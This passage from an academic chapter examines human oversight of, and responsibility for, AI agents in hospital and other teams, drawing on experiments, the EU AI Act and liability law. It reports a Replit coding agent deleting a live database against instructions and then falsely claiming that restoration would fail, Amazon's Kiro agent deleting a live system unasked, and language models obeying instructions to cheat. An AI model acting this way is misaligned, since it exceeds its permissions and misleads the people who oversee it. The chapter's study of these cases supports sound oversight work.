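In the chapter's main example, a person negotiates with the help of an AI agent and wants a fair outcome. Fairness could mean dividing in proportion to what each side contributed, dividing about equally, or giving more to the side with greater need. Suppose two partners invested €80 and €20 and have €100 to divide. Dividing by investment gives them €80 and €20, dividing equally gives them €50 each, and dividing by need could favour the smaller investor. A person who had thought of only one of these may notice the others when an agent calculates them all at once, but the calculation doesn't determine which kind of fairness is appropriate.

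Although a person approves every change, the agent has considerable influence in this loop because its measurements affect what people discuss. If it counted late letters but not embarrassed patients, the ward would probably send letters faster without reducing patients' embarrassment. Staff and patients therefore need a way to start a review without waiting for the agent to detect a problem.

### Triage under time pressure

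In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) had health care professionals try three divisions of labour in a simulated medical triage. Participants had to make moral choices quickly, with too few resources to treat everybody as the guidelines required. With decision support, the agent advised and the professional decided. With dynamic task allocation, the agent made some decisions and passed the morally sensitive ones to the professional. With supervised autonomy, the agent decided and the professional oversaw it.

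The professionals found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could see the consequences soon afterwards, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. The paper suggests that they were too pressed for time or trusted the agent too much.

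This study was exploratory, and people can feel in control without having it. But the finding about delay is worrying for the ward, because the effects of a discharge letter appear after the patient has left and the nurse can't see them. The hospital could tell her the next day how the families reacted.

### An agent that shares out the decisions

In the Delft doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) tests dynamic task allocation with more participants. In an experiment Verhagen ran with Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman, 72 people each supervised two agents searching for victims in simulated burning buildings. The agents faced four kinds of moral decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue somebody.

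For each decision, the agent predicted how morally sensitive people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 6. The formulas came from a survey in which 54 people rated situations built from features that expert firefighters considered important. For a rescue, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·T − 0.48·D

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 50 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, M is 6.47 − 2.5 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left, it is 5.47.

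The less autonomous agent kept decisions up to 3.5 and passed the rest to the person, while the more autonomous one kept them up to 5.0. In the example with 50 minutes left, only the less autonomous agent would ask, but with 20 minutes left, both would. Participants could always take a decision back or hand it to the agent.

| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions allocated to the person | 70.62% | 18.58% |
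| Average moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Average trust in competence (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Average score for meaningful human control | 50.58% | 46.90% |

The differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in competence was not. Participants also overrode the less autonomous agent's allocations less often. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy.

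There is little direct evidence for this preference. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the agents differed, even though one left them almost four times as many decisions as the other. Among those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and had a degree. They were recruited from the university and personal contacts.

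The control score is an attempt to measure tracing. It is the lowest of five measures, which cover how much control people felt, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened correctly, and how responsible they felt. Using the lowest makes sense because a nurse who understands everything but has no time to intervene isn't in control. Understanding of the agent was most often the lowest measure, determining the score in 39.46% of cases.

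Elsewhere in the thesis, Verhagen compares two imaginary operators to show that the final score can mislead. An overloaded operator understands the robot and their own moral responsibility well but has no capacity to interact with the robot, and scores 0. An inexperienced operator is mediocre at all three and scores 2. The overloaded operator has only one problem to fix, despite the lower score. The nurse with forty letters resembles this operator, so the hospital should give her fewer letters before it trains her.

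The scoring also favours the less autonomous agent. The experiment treats 4.2 as the point from which a person should decide, because that is where the people surveyed began to feel uncomfortable with a machine deciding. Participants with the more autonomous agent therefore lost points unless they took back every decision between 4.2 and 5.0, while those with the less autonomous agent made no mistakes on this measure if they never intervened. Poor intervention determined the final score in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1.37% with the less autonomous one. This could explain some of the gap of less than four points in the control scores.

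Still, people in that range took back only about 27% of the decisions that, by this standard, they should have made themselves. A right to override an agent offers little protection if people seldom use it, so it is safer for the agent to pass sensitive decisions to a person by default.

The right point may not be 4.2, and Verhagen admits that no objective standard exists. Comfort measures what people accept, and Dignum warns that what people accept is not always morally acceptable. For example, patients who have paid their own bills might be comfortable with an agent that denies taxis to people who have not.

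### Explaining the consequences

The experiment also compared explanations. All participants saw the situation, the options, the allocation and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing more, another saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

People who saw the consequences took more decisions away from the agents. With the more autonomous agent, the difference grew once the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1. In interviews, they often mentioned control and responsibility, and one said that an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions. But the overall association between the type of explanation and people's interventions was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), and the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on the control score.

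The experiment also doesn't show that the participants decided better than the agents would have, since most teams rescued all the victims whichever agent they had. Verhagen wrote the lists of consequences by hand in advance, while an agent in a hospital would have to work them out itself and might leave out an important one.

Even so, the discharge agent could easily apply the finding. It could tell the nurse that the family will learn about the diabetes if the sentence stays in the letter, and may not have insulin ready tomorrow evening if the sentence is removed. It would say this instead of telling her that the letter is sensitive because it contains health data.

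### Choosing from the agent's options

In another of Verhagen's studies, the person makes every decision, but the robot chooses the options. A search robot called TEAMS proposes three destinations, explains them, and drives to the one the operator picks. Verhagen compared it with a robot that operators steer by joystick, and blurred the camera image to imitate smoke.

Four people tried both TEAMS and steering with a joystick. They liked TEAMS and found steering frustrating. With TEAMS they crashed less (a median of 0.5 times, against 3) but explored fewer rooms in the time allowed (37.5%, against 87.5%). Another 26 people only watched videos, and they preferred the joystick. They rated its usability at 64.62 out of 100, against 47.02 for TEAMS, and thought TEAMS would be more work for the operator. The two groups disagreed so clearly that opinions about videos are probably a poor guide to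 working with a robot, though the hands-on evidence comes from only four people.

Two of the four complained that they could choose only among the robot's three suggestions. An experienced firefighter who watched the videos wanted to be able to take full manual control sometimes. The same problem can arise with moral decisions. If the discharge agent offers the nurse a full letter tonight or no letter until noon, she makes the final decision, but the agent has already excluded the short letter. The person needs a way to reject all the options and propose a different one.

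### Sending disagreements to a second person

In all these designs, the agent influences the person before she decides. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose instead that a person and an AI system judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Either way, at least one person has chosen the final answer.

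If people are right with probability h and the AI system with probability a, and all their judgements are independent, the tree is right with probability

h·a + h·(1 − a)·h + (1 − h)·a·h

The terms cover the case where the first person and the AI system are both right, and the two cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI system 80%, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time. This is better than the AI system alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). The advantage shrinks if people and the AI system tend to make the same mistakes.

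Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and machine judgements on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrests. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI system's advice and then decides. It uses ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI system explained its advice. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people were barely better than chance.

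The tree is more accurate overall because people tend to stick to their own opinion. Advised people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with a correct AI system 71% of the time. When the AI system was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI system's error only 47% of the time. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI system was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI system was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses.

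So an average gain can hide a loss for some people. If a system's mistakes were concentrated among patients who speak little English, the tree could improve the hospital's overall accuracy while making things worse for them. The hospital would have to decide whether that was fair, and the accuracy figure wouldn't help it decide.

A more basic problem is that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, but no test shows whether a frightened family ought to know about a diagnosis. Sometimes there is a right answer, but the people deciding don't have the authority to decide. If the nurse and the agent independently agree that the daughter should know about the insulin, the tree sends the letter without further review, even though nobody has asked the patient. Their agreement may be good evidence that the letter would help, but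 it doesn't give them permission to send it.

The tree could still help with the factual questions within a moral decision. For example, the question of whether a letter reveals a medical condition has a fairly clear answer, but both nurses and AI systems sometimes get it wrong. The nurse could judge the letter before seeing the agent's assessment, and a colleague could settle any disagreement. If the letter reveals a condition, the decision goes to the patient.

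### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human control in Article 14, which applies to the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
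- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than the confirmation tree, which adds a second person only after a disagreement. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

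These requirements resemble tracing much more than tracking. They specify what the overseer must be able to understand and do, but not which decisions a person must make. Both of Verhagen's agents could probably comply formally because participants could override either one, though they seldom overrode the more autonomous agent when they should have.

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The list includes emergency triage of patients, so a triage agent would have to comply from December 2027. The discharge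 agent might never have to, because it only drafts plans and letters and books transport.

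## Who is responsible for what the team does

Rules on human oversight determine who must be able to stop an agent, but not who is responsible for the harm if nobody stops it. Suppose the patient whose daughter rang the ward was shaking because the agent had copied her evening insulin dose into her discharge plan as 14 units instead of 4. A doctor approved the plan, a nurse handed it over, and the patient followed it.

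### Kinds of responsibility

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something happens or does not happen. The doctor had this duty for the dose before she opened the plan. Backward-looking responsibility is for something that has already happened, such as the overdose. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) illustrates forward-looking responsibility with a picnic where Alice handles transport and Bob prepares the food. "Alice" could be a self-driving car, in which case whoever gives it the job must make sure it can handle the conditions it will meet.

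After the overdose, people on the ward could mean four different things by asking who was responsible:

- Causal responsibility: whose actions helped bring the overdose about? The agent's copying error did, and so did the doctor's approval and the patient's own injection.
- Blame: who deserves moral criticism? Yazdanpanah and colleagues tie blame to knowledge. In an example they take from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, a child kills her father while playing with a pistol. She caused his death, but she may not be to blame if she didn't know what a pistol can do. The patient is in a similar position, since she trusted the plan.
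- Accountability: who has to answer for a task? The doctor must explain her approval even if it turns out that she did nothing wrong.
- Liability: who bears the legal consequences, for instance by paying compensation? Yazdanpanah and colleagues define liability as responsibility for violating a norm that carries a sanction. This is too narrow, because the law makes some parties pay for damage without any violation on their part.

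An AI agent can clearly cause outcomes and have tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it can be blamed or held liable. In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) consider it reasonable to assign a degree of blameworthiness to anything with a degree of autonomy. They also hold that retribution is meaningless for a machine, so the purpose of a sanction is to steer its behaviour. The 2022 paper refers instead to a degree of liability, which is hard to reconcile with its denial that it proposes to treat an artefact as liable.

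Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, classify the technology in a hybrid team as amoral or non-moral and reserve moral agency for competent persons. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which makes it easy to confuse freedom from supervision with Kant's moral self-government. They argue that when a company attributes a failure to the system's "autonomous behaviour", it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it. Sarma's claim that only the human can be responsible leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning.

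An agent can give a false explanation of its actions, even though its ability to explain them may make it seem accountable. In 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin tried out a coding agent from the company Replit for 12 days. According to Medsker and Virmani, it deleted a database with records of over 1,200 executives although he had told it not to touch live data. It then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it himself. Unlike a person, the agent did not risk a job or reputation by giving such an answer.

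For liability the position is simpler, because an agent has no money with which to compensate the patient.

### Working out who could have prevented the harm

Multi-agent researchers have tried to make parts of backward-looking responsibility computable. Under one approach, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues trace to Bulling and Dastani in 2013, a group is responsible for an outcome if its members had a joint plan that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did. The group can be a single person or AI agent. It makes sense to look for the smallest groups that qualify, since adding bystanders to a group never reduces its power to prevent the outcome.

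The test also works in advance. Before the discharge, the hospital could ask which staff can stop a wrong dose, and give one of them the duty to do so.

The other approach comes from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*. They measure how far an outcome was from depending on one party alone. The degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's action made the difference. If no such changes exist, the degree is 0. They illustrate this with an election between two candidates. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. The degree is then 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth.

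On the ward, the result depends on how many people review the plan and what happens when they disagree. The second reviewer is a pharmacist. The table covers the case where every reviewer misses the mistake.

| Who reviews the plan | Smallest groups that could have prevented the overdose | Degree of each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor alone | The agent; the doctor | 1 |
| The doctor and the pharmacist, and both must approve | The agent; the doctor; the pharmacist | 1 |
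| The doctor and the pharmacist, and one approval is enough | The agent; the doctor and the pharmacist together | 1/2 |

Adding a second reviewer halves the first reviewer's responsibility only in the last row. If both must approve, either of them could have stopped the plan by objecting, so neither is less responsible because of the other. If one approval is enough, the doctor's objection would have changed nothing, because the pharmacist had also approved the plan. One other thing, the pharmacist's approval, would have had to change for the doctor's decision to matter, so k is 1.

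The degrees are not shares of a whole. In the second row, the doctor, the pharmacist and the agent each have a degree of 1, so the hospital couldn't use these numbers to divide a compensation bill.

The reviewers in the second row would get less credit for a success than responsibility for a failure. If both had spotted the mistake, each would have a degree of only 1/2 for stopping it, because the other would have stopped it anyway. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use this feature to measure how well a system withstands failures. A job that only one team member can do fails whenever that member does. Adding a second member who can do it makes each only partly responsible and lets the team lose one of them, but it duplicates some work.

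The agent has a degree of 1 in every row, since the overdose would not have happened if it had copied the dose correctly. This number measures only causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of the person's degrees of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If the doctor reviews plans alone and believes that one draft in 50 contains a dangerous dose, her degree of blame for approving this draft unread is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If she believes it is one in five, her degree of blame is 0.2.

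Taken literally, this rewards a doctor for naive trust in the agent. The calculation can instead use what she *should* have believed, given her training and the agent's record, but then somebody has to decide what a reasonable doctor would have known, as courts do in negligence cases.

### When only the group is responsible

Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate a harder problem with an old legal puzzle. A traveller in the desert has two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen and the other, acting separately, empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Neither enemy could have prevented the death alone, because the other's act was enough to kill the traveller, but together they could have. If responsibility requires the power to avoid the death, the pair is responsible but neither individual is, which the literature calls a responsibility void. The two reviewers in the last row of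 the table are in the same position.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each individual a degree of responsibility, but that degree depends on how much detail the model includes. If the model contains only the two acts and the death, each enemy has a degree of 1/2. If it also records that the victim died of thirst and not of poison, the one who emptied the canteen keeps a degree of 1/2 and the poisoner gets 0. Most people would want to punish both, since both tried to kill him, so they evidently care about more than causal responsibility.

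Another way to divide a group's responsibility is to use economists' methods for sharing joint costs. Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2021) note that such methods have desirable fairness properties but take too much computation for large groups. For a team of 20, a method that compares every possible subgroup must evaluate over a million of them.

For a hospital, the avoidance test has a more practical weakness: too many parties pass it. The director could have hired another pharmacist. The firm that built the agent could have made it flag any dose that differed from the patient's chart. Even the patient's daughter might have prevented the overdose by asking why the dose had gone up. Forward-looking responsibility shortens the list, because the doctor had a duty to check the dose and the daughter didn't. A hospital that never assigned this duty will find it hard to determine afterwards who failed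 to carry it out.

Someone can also have the power to prevent something in theory but not in practice, as with the nurse's forty letters. If a model lists "check the dose" among the doctor's available actions, it will count her as responsible even if she has no time to check. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest linking people's degree of responsibility to the resources they controlled at the time. On a ward, the scarcest resource is usually time, and the doctor's manager decides how much of it she gets.

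Sometimes the only way to avoid one harm is to cause another. If a car can spare one pedestrian only by hitting and killing a second, it causes a death but has no harmless option. Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe assigning responsibility in such cases as an open problem and propose starting from a ranking of norms.

Another proposal is for agents to consider responsibility when choosing what to do. An agent would lower the value of an action according to how responsible it would be for any resulting harm, much as it would subtract a penalty for breaking a norm. It might then drive more cautiously or gather more information before acting. But an agent that tries to reduce its own accountability could learn to have a tired nurse sign off on a dose instead of checking the dose itself.

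### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms. People have traditionally blamed a machine's maker or operator, assuming that these people control the machine and can predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what they could not foresee or control, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot close.

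Someone may be responsible for a mistake even if nobody could have predicted it. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but everybody knows that dogs bite. Similarly, the ward could not have known that the agent would turn a 4 into a 14 that evening, but everybody knows that software can copy things wrongly. People can have a duty to guard against a foreseeable kind of mistake, and they are at fault if they don't.

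Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that when people and machines work together, people usually set the goal, supervise the machine and can stop or change it, so they are responsible for its conduct roughly as a commander is for that of subordinates. This argument is less convincing when an agent works all night with no supervisor awake, although someone still decided to let it run unsupervised.

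Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. In a culpability gap, harm occurs and no person is to blame for it. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to one another or to those affected why it happened. In a public accountability gap, officials can't give the public such an explanation. In an active responsibility gap, which is forward-looking, the people who build and use a system don't know what they ought to ensure, or have no motive to ensure it.

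This division seems more useful than a general yes or no because the remedies differ. A log of what the agent read and wrote would help the ward explain the overdose to the patient, but it wouldn't make anybody more culpable. Training would help the staff understand their duties. The culpability gap may not need closing. If everyone had taken reasonable care and still missed the mistake, the overdose would be an accident. Hospitals had accidents long before AI, such as unforeseeable allergic reactions, and patients can receive compensation for them without anyone being found culpable.

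### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. On the ward, the person blamed would most likely be the doctor who approved the dose, or even the nurse who handed over the plan.

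Medsker and Virmani cite an outage at Amazon in December 2025 as an example. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows cloud customers what they spend. Without asking anyone, it deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and never extended it to the agent.

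Medsker and Virmani describe the engineer as taking the blame for a failure that no human could have prevented. Nobody could have stepped in once the deletion had started, but their account suggests that narrower permissions or a second approval for the agent's actions could have prevented it. The avoidance test therefore points to whoever was in charge of permissions and whoever left the agent out of the approval rule. "User error" covers at most the first of these. Medsker and Virmani report no penalty for the engineer, so it isn't clear how much blame anyone absorbed.

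### Responsibility as something people owe each other

Lyreskog and colleagues think the usual theories fail for large hybrid teams because they locate responsibility in the wrong place. Theories of individual responsibility generally require that a person caused the outcome, knew what it would involve and could reasonably have acted otherwise. Theories of collective responsibility generally require that all members know they belong to the group, identify with it, intend the outcome as a group and contribute to that outcome.

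Both sets of conditions may fail in a complex hybrid intelligence system. Such a system adapts as it runs, small changes in one part can have large effects elsewhere, and the behaviour of the whole can't be derived from its parts in isolation. A network of discharge, transport and pharmacy agents, each working with different staff, could produce an overdose that no member intended or foresaw. Many of the staff would not know they belonged to the same system.

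Lyreskog and colleagues define responsibility as a relation between parties. P has backward-looking responsibility to Q for X if it is fitting for Q to hold P responsible for X. P has forward-looking responsibility to Q for X if P owes it to Q to see to it that X. Like Parks, they build on relational autonomy, an idea they take from health and care research.

On this approach, forward-looking responsibility comes first. One reason given is that blame and praise can help a relationship but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it, while people can hardly maintain a relationship without future obligations to each other. Another is that studies of systems usually aim to improve them. After the overdose, a relational inquiry would examine what the ward owes this patient now, and what the doctor, the pharmacist and the software firm owe one another before the next discharge.

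The definitions are useful because they always specify to whom somebody is responsible. The firm may owe the hospital a working product, while the hospital owes the patient an explanation. But the account is thin as a theory of blame, because it doesn't cover when it is fitting for the patient to hold the doctor responsible, which is what she would want to know. Promising better checks in the future does little for a patient who is already in intensive care. And if a hospital routinely considered only how to prevent future harm, careless staff and suppliers would have less to fear. The account is a short conceptual proposal, and Lyreskog and colleagues did not test it on a real team.

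### What a job title does to a reviewer

If people lose sight of who is responsible, they may also check less carefully. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether calling an AI system an employee has this effect. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

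In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same across these three groups. Afterwards, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

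They could also ask for a further review, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most. The main analysis covers 813 people.

The table compares the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label, first for everybody and then for managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors.

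| | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for a further review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

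In the full sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. In the subgroup, accuracy fell by about 16% and requests for further review rose by about 44%. Wiles and colleagues think the title matters only where the organisation has made it credible.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. If 23% of the 813 managers were in the subgroup, it had only about 60 managers for each label. The difference between the subgroup and the other managers was significant at the usual 5% level for accuracy and further reviews, but only at the 10% level for accountability. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign managers to organisations, and organisations that list agents are larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Checks for company size, industry and managers' own use of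 AI did not reproduce the pattern, but other differences between the organisations could still explain it.

Summaries for business readers have not always distinguished the two results. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) attributes the shifts of 9 and 8 points to a study of more than 1,200 managers but does not mention that the shifts appeared only in the subgroup.

The extra requests for review look more reasonable than Wiles suggests in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, where Wiles describes the managers as "kicking it down the road". By the draft's own measure, managers in the subgroup judged better whether they needed help when the label was "AI employee". The share who chose correctly, asking for help after a poor review or not asking after a good one, rose by about 17 percentage points. They had missed more errors and seem to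 have suspected it. On the ward, a doctor who is unsure about a dose is right to ask the pharmacist, provided the pharmacist has time to look.

### Whom managers would hold responsible

A Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders asked who should answer for a consequential mistake by an AI agent. According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee who used the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many weren't sure. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* adds that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work but require a person's approval before it takes effect, and only 17% let it act by itself under monitoring. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said senior executives most often told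 him they had never thought about who would be responsible.

The respondents may disagree less than it seems. Someone who names the employee may be thinking of blame, while someone who names the risk team may be thinking of who should have had rules in place. A question that allows only one answer can't separate these. There is still a practical danger that each of the three can assume one of the others is checking. Entrepreneur reports that a mistake in an agent's instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to over 18,000 of a retailer's customers in less than six hours.

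Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the United States. Three in four believed that IT leadership would have to answer if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. If they are right on both counts, IT leaders will be held responsible for agents that their departments never approved. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and profits from this concern.

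Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to do wrong on purpose. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In one task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit, so they could cheat without telling the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

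When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But language models were far more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

A hospital has far more at stake than a die roll for a few coins, but a hospital manager can also give an agent a vague goal. If a manager tells the discharge agent to "get beds free by noon" and it skips a consent check, the manager can sincerely say that nobody ordered it to. The manager's causal responsibility is easy to establish, since the manager set the goal. Blame depends on whether the manager knew, or should have known, how an agent was likely to reach it.

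### What courts and legislators have settled

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and Air Canada had refused his claim for the reduction. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the airline's argument, held it responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

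The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is unsurprising. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) cites a legal report that found regulators and courts consistently leave ultimate responsibility with human decision-makers. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was simple, with one victim, one false statement, one company and a tribunal that could hear the claim. The overdose on the ward involves a hospital, a software firm, a doctor and perhaps the developer of the underlying language model, and the patient would have to find out which of them made the mistake.

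The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault remain a matter of national law.

Medsker and Virmani treat the withdrawal as part of a general retreat by regulators. They leave out the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which in some respects requires less of the patient. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer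 to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones.

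Much of Matthias's argument does not apply under the directive, because a manufacturer can be liable for behaviour that it did not predict. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they assess whether it is defective. Part of the problem remains, however, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may limit this defence.

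The directive would also treat the agent's two possible mistakes differently. The overdose is a physical injury, so the patient could claim compensation from the manufacturer if the agent was defective. If the agent had revealed her diabetes to her family, she could not claim under the directive, because a breach of privacy does not by itself count as damage. She would have to claim under data protection law instead, normally against the hospital.

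## Writing down the design requirements and testing agents against them

Liability law applies only after the overdose has happened. To find out beforehand whether the discharge agent is fit for the ward, the hospital has to write requirements precise enough that a test could show the agent failing them. "Respect the patient's privacy" is too vague for this, but a nurse and a programmer could take an afternoon to test "Send no letter that mentions a medical condition unless the patient's consent is on record when the letter goes out."

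### Seven requirements and how to test them

The table lists what an agent in such a team must be able to do and, for each requirement, a test the hospital could run with invented patients before the agent writes to a real family.

| Requirement | Test | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Know which norms apply | Repeat one discharge, changing a single fact each time, such as whether the patient has consented | The letter stays the same when it should change, or changes because the ward needs the bed |
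| Settle conflicts | Set up one conflict that the hospital's ranking covers and one that it doesn't | It departs from the ranking, or decides the unranked conflict by itself |
| Stay within its authorisation | Leave open a file that would speed up the task but that nobody has authorised the agent to use | The records system's log shows that the agent opened it |
| Obtain consent | Withdraw the patient's consent a minute before the letter is due | The letter goes out |
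| Refuse with reasons | Mix forbidden instructions with harmless ones that sound similar | It obeys a forbidden one, refuses a harmless one, or gives a reason that wasn't the real obstacle |
| Hand decisions over | Give it a decision that belongs to a person at three in the morning, and let its first call go unanswered | It acts anyway, or stops without making sure that somebody has taken over |
| Leave a record | Plant a wrong dose, then give the logs to someone who wasn't there | That person can't work out who could have caught the mistake and whose job it was |

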